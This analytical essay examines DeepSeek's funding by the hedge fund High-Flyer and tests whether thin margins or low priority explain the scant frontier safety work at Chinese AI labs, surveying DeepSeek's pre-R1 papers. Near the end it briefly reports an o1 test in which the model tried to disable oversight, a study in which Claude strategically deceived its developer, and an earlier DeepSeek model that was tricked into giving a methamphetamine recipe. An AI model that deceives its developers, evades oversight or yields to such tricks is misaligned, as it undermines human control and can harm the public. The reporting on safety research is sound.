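# DeepSeek's hedge-fund financing and the thin-margin explanation for scarce safety work

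## What is the thin-margin explanation, and why does DeepSeek bear on it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 through High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund (one that trades using mathematical models) that he had co-founded earlier. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until outside investors arrived in 2026. By that summer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, DeepSeek was partly state-owned and still had no conventional business model. It publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's filters. The company became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering.

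DeepSeek published almost nothing on severe AI risks in the eighteen months between its founding and the release of R1. Other Chinese developers have also published little, and one possible reason, the thin-margin explanation, is that a price war and small profits leave them no money for such work. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation easily, because it had a rich parent company and had itself started the price war.

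### Frontier safety and content safety

Frontier safety work is research, testing and policy aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Julia Chen draws the boundary in much the same place in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, published in her newsletter, Inferential Gap (2026). She has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Julia Chen*. Some of this work needs few resources, such as a written policy on when to hold back a dangerous model, which takes a few people's time. Large-scale testing also uses compute, the chips and running time that a developer needs to train, test and serve its models. Engineers measure compute in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip working for one hour. A third-party evaluation, designed and run by a body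 other than the developer, can reduce what the developer spends on testing.

Content safety is a different job, which is to keep a model from producing illegal, offensive or politically forbidden text. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz describes seeing it in practice during two weeks in China in July 2026. An answer to a sensitive question starts to appear on the screen and then vanishes because a separate monitor has cut the model off. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* raises the possibility that the labs still carry "primary responsibility" for ideological control in-house.

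Chinese law regulates content safety much more strictly than frontier safety. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must satisfy the regulator on content, and the consequences of failing can be serious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Chen writes in *Inferential Gap* that China's AI regulations require neither frontier safety frameworks nor tests for dangerous capabilities, and that they do not cover models a company uses internally or weights it uploads to a public site. A Chinese developer can therefore spend a good deal on content safety without spending anything on frontier safety.

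How little the companies appear to do on frontier safety depends on the measure used. In May 2026, Chen checked the latest release documents of eight leading Chinese developers and found no safety evaluation results. Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution, cites a higher count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, which found that five of ten major companies had recently published a safety evaluation with at least one model. The two counts are compatible because even those five do not publish an evaluation with every release.

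### From the price war to missing safety work

The early steps in the thin-margin explanation are well documented. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model, whose design cut running costs to about 1 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). That was about a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Five days later Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up also known as Z.ai, lowered one of its prices. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut prices. Liang said that July that DeepSeek still made a small profit at its price, while the larger firms had higher costs and were subsidizing their prices. China Innovation Watch (2026) reports that the price of API access, the metered service through which other software calls a model, fell 92 percent in 2024, and attributes the fall to DeepSeek.

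Low prices squeezed margins, the share of sales revenue left after the cost of providing the service. AI Proem's *Part II*, an essay on Chinese language models as a business, attributes this to "competition that races to zero" and to big platforms that bundle and subsidise their models. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* adds that customers can switch freely between nearly identical models, so sellers can compete only on price. DIGITIMES's *New Chinese AI service startup analysis* found that revenue at the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax was rising fast while their losses widened and their capital ran down.

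Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who toured the main Chinese labs in spring 2026, reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that all of them wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get. A lab that earns little and cannot buy enough hardware must choose what to drop. Frontier safety work brings in no revenue and no Chinese regulation requires it, so according to the thin-margin explanation, labs drop it first.

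That conclusion is the weak step in the argument, and nobody appears to have made the whole argument. The writers who describe the price war do not discuss safety. Among those who do, Chen comes closest to a full account of why Chinese companies hold back, but her May 2026 essay in Inferential Gap never mentions price wars or margins. She gives three causes: developers doubt the extreme risks, they face weak outside pressure to act on them, and they are trying to catch up with American rivals on too few chips. Under those conditions, she writes, safety work loses out to "technical, commercial, and compliance work" that bears more directly on a company's survival. This is an argument about opportunity cost, and it would also hold for a company with healthy profits that was behind and short of chips. Chen says she is unsure how her causes rank.

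Labenz and Chen both link safety work to money, but loosely. Labenz had the impression that large, profitable technology groups such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were readier to do safety work than start-ups, and guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that "maybe they just feel like they have the luxury of paying for it". He also guessed that they might have more to lose or a more mature institutional culture, and admitted that he could not identify the cause. Chen, writing in August 2026 about Z.ai's new safety plans, thought the company was expanding this work as its models became more capable and its financial resources grew. She treats money as one factor, alongside evidence of danger and worry about legal and reputational risk.

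The strong form of the thin-margin explanation, that developers would do frontier safety work if they could afford it, is therefore a reconstruction. It is still worth testing because it implies a remedy. If a lack of money is the cause, then investors, higher prices or subsidised testing would lead developers to do this work without their leaders having to change their minds.

The cost of safety work may also be too small to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test published models for dangerous abilities, run on about $5 million and $15 million a year. It allows $25 million for a big American lab to do the same testing, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it forecasts for training one model. Lab employees whom the author consulted said most of the burden was complexity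 and staff. But testing has a roughly fixed price, so it would take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. For a hypothetical developer with $200 million a year, the same $25 million would be an eighth of the budget. Safeguards that run all the time also cost more than tests. Chen notes that the system OpenAI uses to apply its safety policies has taken up to 16 percent of total compute for some launches.

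### The priorities explanation

The rival account is that developers do little frontier safety work because their leaders rank it low, however much money the company has. More people openly support this account, but they tend to describe someone other than company leaders. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call frontier safety "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth" in China's domestic and international policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that the immediate priority of China's political leaders was innovation for growth. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, ranks misuse, false information and attacks on critical systems as more urgent than catastrophic risks.

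Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected (2026) that researchers at the leading labs wanted AI to be safe but thought it was the government's job to make it so. Lambert got the same impression for Interconnects: few of the researchers he met had developed views on long-term risks, and they saw their role as "to build the best model". Both accounts come from the same trip, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the people interviewed were mostly young researchers who do not set budgets. The accounts show that staff put little pressure on management over safety, so a chief executive who ignored frontier risks would not face a staff revolt.

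### Margin, financing and a simple budget

Both explanations are easier to test if we separate margin from financing, which is the money a company can get from any source, including customers, a parent company, investors or the state. A company can have one without the other. Zhipu earned a 59 percent margin on installing models on its business customers' own machines, which made up 85 percent of its revenue. Yet by China Innovation Watch's count, both Zhipu and MiniMax lost more than $10 for every $1 they took in, and investors covered the losses. DeepSeek sold cheaply and relied on High-Flyer's money. Thin margins can deprive safety work of funding only if nobody makes up the shortfall, so the explanation is really about total budgets.

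A small model makes this exact. Let B be the money a developer has for research and development in a year, from profits and from every other source. Let C0 be the least it must spend on capability, including the content controls the law demands, to stay in business. What remains, B − C0, is its slack. Let a, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight its leaders put on frontier safety, that is, the fraction of the slack they give to it. Then

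safety spending = a × (B − C0), and zero if B is below C0.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Developer | B | C0 | a | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, willing | 100 | 90 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rich, willing | 200 | 90 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Rich, indifferent | 200 | 90 | 0.005 | 0.55 |
| Rich, willing, costly race | 200 | 194.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

When the willing developer's budget doubles from 100 to 200, its safety spending rises elevenfold, from 1 to 11, because the minimum C0 takes up most of the smaller budget. The thin-margin explanation is most plausible in this case, since a company can look careless at a budget of 100 and responsible at 200 with the same people in charge. The indifferent developer spends only 0.55 at a budget of 200, and would need a budget of 290 to spend the 1 that the willing developer spends at 100.

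The thin-margin explanation depends on labs funding a minimum of capability research before they fund safety. Chen's description of companies that are behind and anxious to catch up makes that believable, but models of the same choice can leave the minimum out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with a reference split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Safety keeps its 5 percent there however small the total. If Chinese developers worked that way, thin margins would shrink their safety work in proportion to everything else but never eliminate it.

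### What each explanation predicts

If thin margins are holding Chinese companies back, a developer with plenty of financial slack should do visibly more frontier safety work than its poorer rivals, starting with cheap kinds such as a written policy or a few pages of test results in a technical report. New money should lead it to do more. If priorities are the cause, the developer will spend its slack on bigger models or more research staff and publish about as little safety work as its poorer rivals. Its safety output should then change when something shifts the weight a, such as a new law, a frightening incident or a change of heart among its leaders, even if its budget stays the same.

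DeepSeek before R1 looks like such a developer. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been its problem and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. The timing also counts against the thin-margin explanation. The price war began ten months after DeepSeek's founding, so it cannot account for the company's silence on safety before then.

Prices have since risen, which gives the explanation another test. The Wire China reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had each raised prices several times since late March 2026, in one Tencent case as much as fourfold, and that Zhipu had done the same. Chinese models were still far cheaper than American ones in July, according to Fortune (2026). If thin margins were the obstacle, frontier safety work at these companies should grow as margins widen. Chen's review in May found no sign of such growth, but it came only two months after the increases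 began, which is too soon to expect any.

Arithmetic can't settle the matter, because nobody outside a company observes C0 or a directly, and its own managers may not know them. In the last two rows of the table, an indifferent developer with a low minimum and a willing one that has to spend nearly everything to keep up with its rivals both end at 0.55. DeepSeek's stated goal was artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most human intellectual work, and a company with that goal can regard almost any sum as the minimum. If a developer cannot buy more compute at any price, its true budget is in GPU-hours, and money in the bank is not slack. Comparing one developer before and after its budget jumps is more informative than a single snapshot, because a equals the change in safety spending for each extra unit of money if C0 stays constant, though in a race it seldom does.

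## How was DeepSeek paid for before R1, and how much money could it spare?

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek out of its own research budget, so what DeepSeek could spend before R1 depended on what the hedge fund earned. Both companies are private, so most of what outsiders know about their finances comes from company registers, two interviews with Liang, and reports on the returns the fund's clients received.

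### High-Flyer's money and its chips

Liang and two former classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 and set up High-Flyer in 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. They tried machine learning in 2016 and built it into the firm's products in 2018. In a 2020 brochure, the firm claimed that its flagship product had beaten the CSI 500, an index of smaller Chinese companies, by a total of 120 percentage points over three years. Such results attracted a great deal of client money. Bloomberg put High-Flyer's assets above 90 billion yuan in 2021, and Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that they passed 100 billion yuan for a time that August.

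High-Flyer spent some of its income on two computing clusters. Baptista reported for Reuters that the first, with 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips, cost 200 million yuan and began operating in 2020. The second, with around 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan and was complete a year later. Together they cost about $165 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, about 7.25 yuan to the dollar. High-Flyer had installed all of these chips before the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022.

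In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Waves, Liang told Yu (2023) that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. He said High-Flyer bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do, and compared the purchase to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it. He also said that electricity and maintenance came to about 1 percent of the hardware's cost each year. DeepSeek therefore began with a large stock of compute that High-Flyer had already paid for and could keep running cheaply. Yu cited a report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs at the time.

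### The search for investors and the ownership of the company

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that month that High-Flyer was "one of our funders" and had an adequate research budget. He was also looking for other funders, but he said venture capitalists had concerns about paying for research because they eventually needed to sell their stakes and wanted products on the market soon. When Yu pointed out that a company could not enter the field without $300 million, he replied that DeepSeek's computing power and engineers were worth "half the chips", meaning poker chips. That was about right, since the two clusters had cost a little over half that sum.

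The search failed. Interconnected blames Liang's idealism and lack of a business plan, along with the short horizons and caution of Chinese venture capitalists, and calls the failure a blessing in disguise. It left DeepSeek with no investor who would one day expect a return, but also with no obvious second backer if High-Flyer ran into trouble, since the fund is the only large source of money anyone has identified for the pre-R1 period. Liang said in July 2024 that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and he did not close a round with outside investors until June 2026. He put in around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

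On paper, High-Flyer did not own DeepSeek. In the registration data that Exovera (2025) reproduced, a limited partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99 percent of the company and Liang held 1 percent directly. WireScreen, which compiles Chinese corporate filings, traced the holdings to individuals and found that Liang had 84 percent of DeepSeek and 85 percent of High-Flyer. His partners at the fund, including Zheng Dawei and Xu Jin, shared control of DeepSeek with him. Other figures for his High-Flyer stake are lower. Baptista found that he had 55 percent of the fund and 99 percent of the votes, while Bloomberg assumed a 51 percent stake. High-Flyer is a group of companies, which may explain some of the difference. In all these accounts, Liang controlled both the fund and the AI company, so he could move money from one to the other without persuading an outside shareholder.

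DeepSeek's registered capital, the amount its owners had formally committed, was only 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* reported that Liang added 5 million yuan in April 2026, which raised his direct share to 34 percent. These sums could not have paid for DeepSeek's models, so the money must have reached it in other ways, chiefly through High-Flyer's research spending and the use of its chips. Baptista could not establish how much High-Flyer had put in.

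### Losses, withdrawals and regulators

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had been shrinking for more than a year when DeepSeek began. Bloomberg reported that one of the fund's main products fell 13 percent in the three months to 24 December 2021, while its benchmark index fell 1 percent. Hedgeweek, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the average loss across High-Flyer's funds that quarter at more than 11 percent, the worst among the 28 largest Chinese quant managers. "We feel deeply guilty," the firm told its investors. It had already stopped taking new money and waived its fees for clients who wanted to leave. In March 2022 its marketing head warned clients who were sensitive to volatility that they should withdraw.

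High-Flyer chose some of this shrinkage. Analysts at China Merchants Securities had found that quant funds beat the market by less as their assets grew, so a smaller High-Flyer could hope to trade better. A company that turns clients away is probably not desperate for fees, but it still collects less in fees.

High-Flyer also had to worry about regulators. *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, recounts that in January 2022 High-Flyer publicly denied a rumour that quant funds had caused a fall in Chinese shares by selling together. In early February 2024, shares in small companies, which quant funds held heavily, collapsed in what traders called the quant quake, and many quant products lost over 15 percent within a week, according to Republic World's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to reassure investors amid losses,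 regulatory scrutiny* (2024). High-Flyer wrote to its investors that its strategies had not suited such an extreme market. Government action made the losses worse. Fortune (2024) reported that regulators had curbed the lending of shares to short sellers and restricted selling by some leveraged funds, which forced managers to cut positions. The stock exchanges then barred Lingjun, one of High-Flyer's largest rivals, from trading for three days and promised to watch the whole industry more closely.

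That October High-Flyer gave up its market-neutral products, which bet on some shares and against an index to earn a return whichever way the market moved. According to Bloomberg's *Top China Quant Winds Down Strategy Pummeled by Market Rally* (2024), these products had shrunk to less than 1 billion yuan, and 98 percent of the firm's assets were already in funds that only buy shares. From then on, nearly all its income rose and fell with the Chinese stock market.

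It is unclear how much money High-Flyer still managed. Bloomberg reported more than 50 billion yuan in October 2024 and around 60 billion in January 2025. A month later, according to Yicai Global (2025), a member of High-Flyer's marketing department put the figure at just over 20 billion and called the decline from 2021 a normal fluctuation. The lower figure may cover only one company in the group.

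### What the fund probably earned

Assets under management belong to the clients, and the manager earns fees on them. Writers on DeepSeek can easily overlook this. The introduction to the English translation of Yu's second interview with Liang, from July 2024, describes High-Flyer as "last valued at $8 billion", which is close to the amount of client money it was managing. Bloomberg compared the firm with similar businesses and valued a 51 percent stake at $71 million, or about $140 million for the whole firm. That estimate is probably low, because the firm's chips had cost more.

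No income figure for High-Flyer in 2023 or 2024 appears to be public, but its fees allow a rough estimate. Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund, estimated High-Flyer's 2025 revenue by assuming a yearly management fee of 1 percent of assets and a performance fee of 20 percent of gains. The table applies his rates to the years before R1. Its last row uses a 3.2 percent gain, the average for Chinese quant funds in 2023 according to Asia Financial. The average fund then lost 8.6 percent in the first half of 2024.

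| Assumed assets and yearly gain | Management fee | Performance fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion yuan, no gain | 0.20 billion | none | 0.20 billion yuan ($28 million) |
| 50 billion yuan, no gain | 0.50 billion | none | 0.50 billion yuan ($69 million) |
| 60 billion yuan, 3.2 percent gain | 0.60 billion | 0.38 billion | 0.98 billion yuan ($136 million) |

The last row is a high estimate. Managers often charge a performance fee only once a client's account has risen past its earlier peak, and many of High-Flyer's clients may still have been making up their 2021 losses. High-Flyer also had to pay its staff out of these sums. But the table leaves out any savings the firm and its partners had from the boom years and any earnings from investing their own money. Liang told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer sold directly to its clients and so kept more profit on the same assets than its competitors.

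Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reported that High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6 percent on average in 2025, which Li estimated could have brought in over $700 million in revenue. Nearly all of that would be performance fees. Interconnected repeats the figure as profit, though Li was estimating revenue. The money arrived after R1, so it doesn't show how rich DeepSeek was while it was building V3 and R1.

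### What DeepSeek earned from its models

DeepSeek itself contributed very little to its own funding. Its V2 model was cheap to run, partly because it needed little memory. While a language model writes, it holds in memory a record of every token it has read so far, and V2's design cut that record to between 5 and 13 percent of its usual size. Running V2 cost about a seventh as much as running Llama 3 70B, an open model from the American company Meta. But Liang reported only a small profit on each token, which adds up to much money only if a company sells an enormous number of tokens, and he said that providing cloud services was not DeepSeek's main goal.

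In March 2025 DeepSeek published a figure that seemed to tell a very different story, a theoretical "cost-profit ratio" of 545 percent. It rests on one day of running the V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips that day and 2,224 at the peak, as Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, explains. It assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour, so the day's cost was

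1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072.

DeepSeek calculated revenue by counting every token its models had read or written that day and pricing them all at R1's rates. The Decoder lists these as $0.14 per million input tokens when the system could reuse earlier work, $0.55 when it could not, and $2.19 per million output tokens. This gave revenue of $562,027. On these figures, profit was 545 percent of cost, or 84.5 percent of revenue.

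DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower, it said in the same post, because V3 cost less than R1, it gave discounts at night, and the website and app were free, so only developers using the API paid anything. ThePrint calculated that the theoretical revenue would come to just over $200 million a year. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, put DeepSeek's actual 2025 revenue at about $7 million. The Information's *Deepseek* page implies a similar figure, since it lists revenue of $70 million as of July 2026 after a tenfold increase from 2025.

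If that one day's load had lasted all year, renting the chips would have cost about $32 million, against $7 million of revenue. The load surely varied, and DeepSeek may have owned many of the chips, so the $25 million gap is only a rough guide to the loss. Still, DeepSeek could make a healthy margin on paying customers and lose money on the service as a whole, because it gave most of the service away. Before R1 made the company famous, it had fewer users and very probably even less revenue.

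### What DeepSeek spent

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's spending is the $5.576 million cost of training V3. In the model's technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek's researchers calculated it from 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. They stated that it covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out wages and the cost of serving the model to users, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour.

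A company that buys its chips has to pay for all of them up front, however short the training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would need about 57 days to supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours used. High-Flyer's second cluster cost about 100,000 yuan per chip in 2021. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about 205 million yuan, or $28 million, which is five times the published cost of training. The H800 is a newer chip and probably cost more. Serving users also takes chip time. At the rate DeepSeek published for one day, 64 days of service would use as many GPU-hours as V3's entire final run.

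The total hardware bill is much harder to establish. The group spent at least 1.2 billion yuan, the cost of High-Flyer's two clusters. DeepSeek said that it trained V2 and V3 on H800s and H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so it must have had chips besides the A100s. Dylan Patel, an American chip analyst, guessed that it had at least 50,000 more advanced chips. Bloomberg reported these as H100s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, while the introduction to Yu's 2024 interview calls them "50k Hopper GPUs", a family that also includes the H800 and H20. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, also claimed 50,000 H100s, but Baptista noted that he gave no evidence. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

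At the price High-Flyer paid per chip in 2021, 50,000 chips would have cost 5 billion yuan, nearly $700 million. That equals about five years of High-Flyer's fees on the best assumption in the table above and 25 years on the worst. If Patel was right, Liang had much more money than the fees of 2023 and 2024 brought in, perhaps savings from the boom, or he was renting many of the chips. If Patel was wrong, DeepSeek had a fairly modest budget, and Liang still did not think money was the problem. The second possibility fits the known income better, but the first is still possible.

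### How much was left over

DeepSeek hardly needed revenue before R1. Liang said that money had never been the problem. He had some reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to recruit young researchers to a company with almost no sales, but he also acted as if it were true. He priced close to cost, built no consumer product for most of the period, and had stopped looking for investors by mid-2024. Interconnected adds that without a commercial product, DeepSeek's researchers did not have to compete with a sales team for chips.

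Still, the money was limited. Under the table's assumptions, a cluster like the one High-Flyer bought in 2021 would have cost at least a year's fees, and a bad market could halve those fees just as DeepSeek's costs were rising. A company in that position can't match the spending of the largest American developers, and its founder might reasonably regard all its money as already committed.

Safety work is cheap by comparison, though. Liang told Yu in May 2023 that High-Flyer donated hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and that "we can change that, if needed". Liang himself gave 138 million yuan ($19 million) in 2022 under the pseudonym "an ordinary little pig", according to Jiang, Cao and colleagues. Astral Codex Ten estimated the combined yearly budget of METR and Apollo Research at almost exactly the same amount.

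A testing programme on the American scale, which Astral Codex Ten put at $25 million a year, would have taken nine-tenths of High-Flyer's fees in the table's worst case and a little under a fifth in the best. A team of three or four people who ran a few published tests for dangerous capabilities and wrote down the conditions under which DeepSeek would hold back a model would have cost a small fraction of that, and High-Flyer could have paid for it even in 2024.

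## How much safety work did DeepSeek publish before R1?

DeepSeek published freely before R1, but very little of what it published concerned safety. Between January 2024 and the release of R1 a year later, it issued nine main technical papers on its general language models and its models for coding, mathematics and images. One includes a full safety evaluation, which is about content safety, and none includes frontier safety work.

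### The evaluation of DeepSeek's first general model

DeepSeek LLM, a January 2024 paper on DeepSeek's first general-purpose models, includes a safety evaluation. The company had 20 experts from several fields list harmful subjects and write dozens of test questions on each by hand. Some of the 2,400 questions tried to trick the model, some asked it to play a role, and some ran over several turns of conversation. Reviewers marked each answer from the 67-billion-parameter chat model as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and the team counted refusals as safe.

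| Category | Questions | Safe answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 500 | 486 | 97.2% |
| Infringing other people's legal rights | 500 | 473 | 94.6% |
| Trade secrets and intellectual property | 300 | 281 | 93.7% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 300 | 290 | 96.7% |
| Other safety issues | 800 | 767 | 95.9% |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,297 | 95.7% |

DeepSeek also ran Do-Not-Answer, a public set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline. Its model scored 97.8, slightly above ChatGPT and GPT-4. This was serious work for a six-month-old company.

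The questions measure how a model responds to harmful requests. Tests for severe risks also measure what a model could do for someone who has got past its refusals, such as find an unknown software flaw or guide a beginner through making a pathogen. These tests matter especially for a company that releases open weights, because anyone can download the weights and retrain the model until it stops refusing. DeepSeek's refusals may also have been weaker than the scores suggest. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, mentions an earlier DeepSeek model that was easy to trick and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

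The categories closely follow Chinese regulation. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination, to respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and to avoid harming other people's health, reputation, privacy and similar rights. The first three categories in the table cover the same subjects in nearly the same terms. DeepSeek probably built much of this test because it had to satisfy the regulator, and then published it. Such work belongs to the minimum budget C0, so it is weak evidence of how the company's leaders would use their slack.

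### The other eight papers

In the same month, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, introduced a family of models trained on 87 programming languages. They tested the models on writing code, filling gaps in it, completing code that depends on several files, and solving mathematical problems by writing programs. They searched the training data for passages that matched well-known tests and removed them, but warned that some might remain. They did not test whether the models would help someone write malicious software.

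*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) presented a model that scored 51.7 percent on a set of competition math problems, and introduced the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used to train V2, V3 and R1. In March, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented a model that interprets images in *DeepSeek-VL*. The paper reports results from public image and language tests and from human judges, but has no separate section on safety.

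DeepSeek addressed safety again in May 2024 in its paper on V2, the model that started the price war. It trained the chat version on about 1.5 million example conversations, about 300,000 of which concerned safety. The researchers wrote that they wanted the model to be honest and safe as well as helpful. They reported no safety scores, so readers cannot tell how well the safety training worked.

A month later, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported the first open model to solve more than 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Skill at working through other people's code is useful to attackers as well as programmers. The team used about 40,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, all on code or mathematics, and released the model under a licence that allowed "unrestricted commercial use".

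DeepSeek published two more papers in December 2024. *DeepSeek-VL2* (2024) describes a stronger image model, which could recognise landmarks and explain jokes in memes. The more important paper was the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its main comparison of chat models has 22 rows of scores, covering knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese, and none of them measures safety. Another table has a safety column, but it reports results from RewardBench, which tests how well a model can pick the better of two answers. V3 scored 87.0 on the safety questions, and 89.5 when the researchers took a majority of six votes. These scores measure how well V3 judges other answers, not how safe its own answers are.

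DeepSeek did borrow a safety technique for V3, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to make models less harmful. In this method, a model grades answers against written principles. DeepSeek used V3's own votes as feedback and reported that V3 did better in "subjective evaluations", but gave no figures for harmful answers. The limitations the researchers discussed were V3's heavy hardware requirements and its speed. Their research plans covered model design, training data, reasoning and better ways to measure ability.

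The V3 figures also show that this kind of training takes little compute. Post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, used 5,000 of the final run's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or less than 0.2 percent. That figure excludes the work of preparing the examples, which mostly takes people's time.

The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, mentions safety training to explain a poor result. DeepSeek wrote that R1 did worse than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese because its safety training had made it refuse some of them. Without that training, the researchers wrote, its accuracy would have been above 70 percent.

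| Date | Model | What the paper contains on safety | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | 2,400-question test and Do-Not-Answer | Content |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder | Nothing found | |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Nothing found | |
| March 2024 | DeepSeek-VL | Nothing found | |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 300,000 safety conversations in training, no scores | Content |
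| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Nothing found | |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-VL2 | Nothing found | |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Score as a judge of answers | Content, marginally |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, first version | One remark on a side effect of safety training | Content |

Of the nine papers that introduced DeepSeek's main models, four touch on content safety, one reports how safe the model's own answers were, and none contains frontier safety work. This count leaves out narrower papers on architecture, theorem proving and image generation. It may have missed a sentence on content safety in an appendix, but that would not amount to frontier safety work.

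### What other developers published at the time

The largest American developers published much more. Singer notes that OpenAI rated the risk that its o1 model would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "medium". OpenAI's December 2024 report on the model also included a test by Apollo Research in which o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases. That same month, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, published an experiment in which Claude strategically deceived its developer in 12 percent of cases when it had reason to believe that its answers would be used in training.

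OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, so Meta is a closer comparison. DeepSeek measured V3 against Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. In its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported two studies of severe misuse. In one, 62 of its own staff attempted hacking tasks with and without the model's help. In the other, small teams planned a chemical or biological attack under the same two conditions. Meta did not find that the model gave people a significant advantage in either study. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, though, and studies like these take many people's time.

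Smaller Western developers did less. The French start-up Mistral, which also releases open weights, reported in its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B that the model declined all 175 harmful requests when given suitable instructions. That test was smaller than DeepSeek's first evaluation, and the paper did not discuss weapons or hacking. So DeepSeek was not unusually careless for a small open-weights company in early 2024. DeepSeek is harder to excuse for publishing less on safety in December than it had in January, since by then it was comparing V3 with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

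DeepSeek could also have run a cheap safety test. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and its collaborators released WMDP, a free set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark, on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. V2 cost about 1 yuan per million tokens to run, so if each of 3,000 questions used 1,000 tokens, the test would have cost about 3 yuan, or 40 cents. Such a test is only a rough guide to danger, because a model that knows facts about pathogens may not be able to help someone make one. But DeepSeek's researchers were already running dozens of similar benchmarks, and the cost of adding one more would have been negligible.

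### The December 2024 commitments

DeepSeek did make public safety commitments in December 2024, when it and 16 other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed the endorsement among the main developments of the following months. The signatories promised to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research. According to Singer, the testing includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to find severe threats. The commitments also mention safety measures for open-source projects, which matter directly to DeepSeek.

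Elmgren and colleagues say these promises closely mirror those that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Singer also found similar and sometimes identical wording, but noted that the Chinese text puts more weight on the security of data and infrastructure. The core of the Seoul text is a promise to define red lines, meaning levels of dangerous ability that a model should not cross, and to say what the company will do if one does. Red lines would have been the most demanding part for a company like DeepSeek, since it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Singer suggests that the government wanted to look welcoming towards AI and that red lines could have seemed too restrictive.

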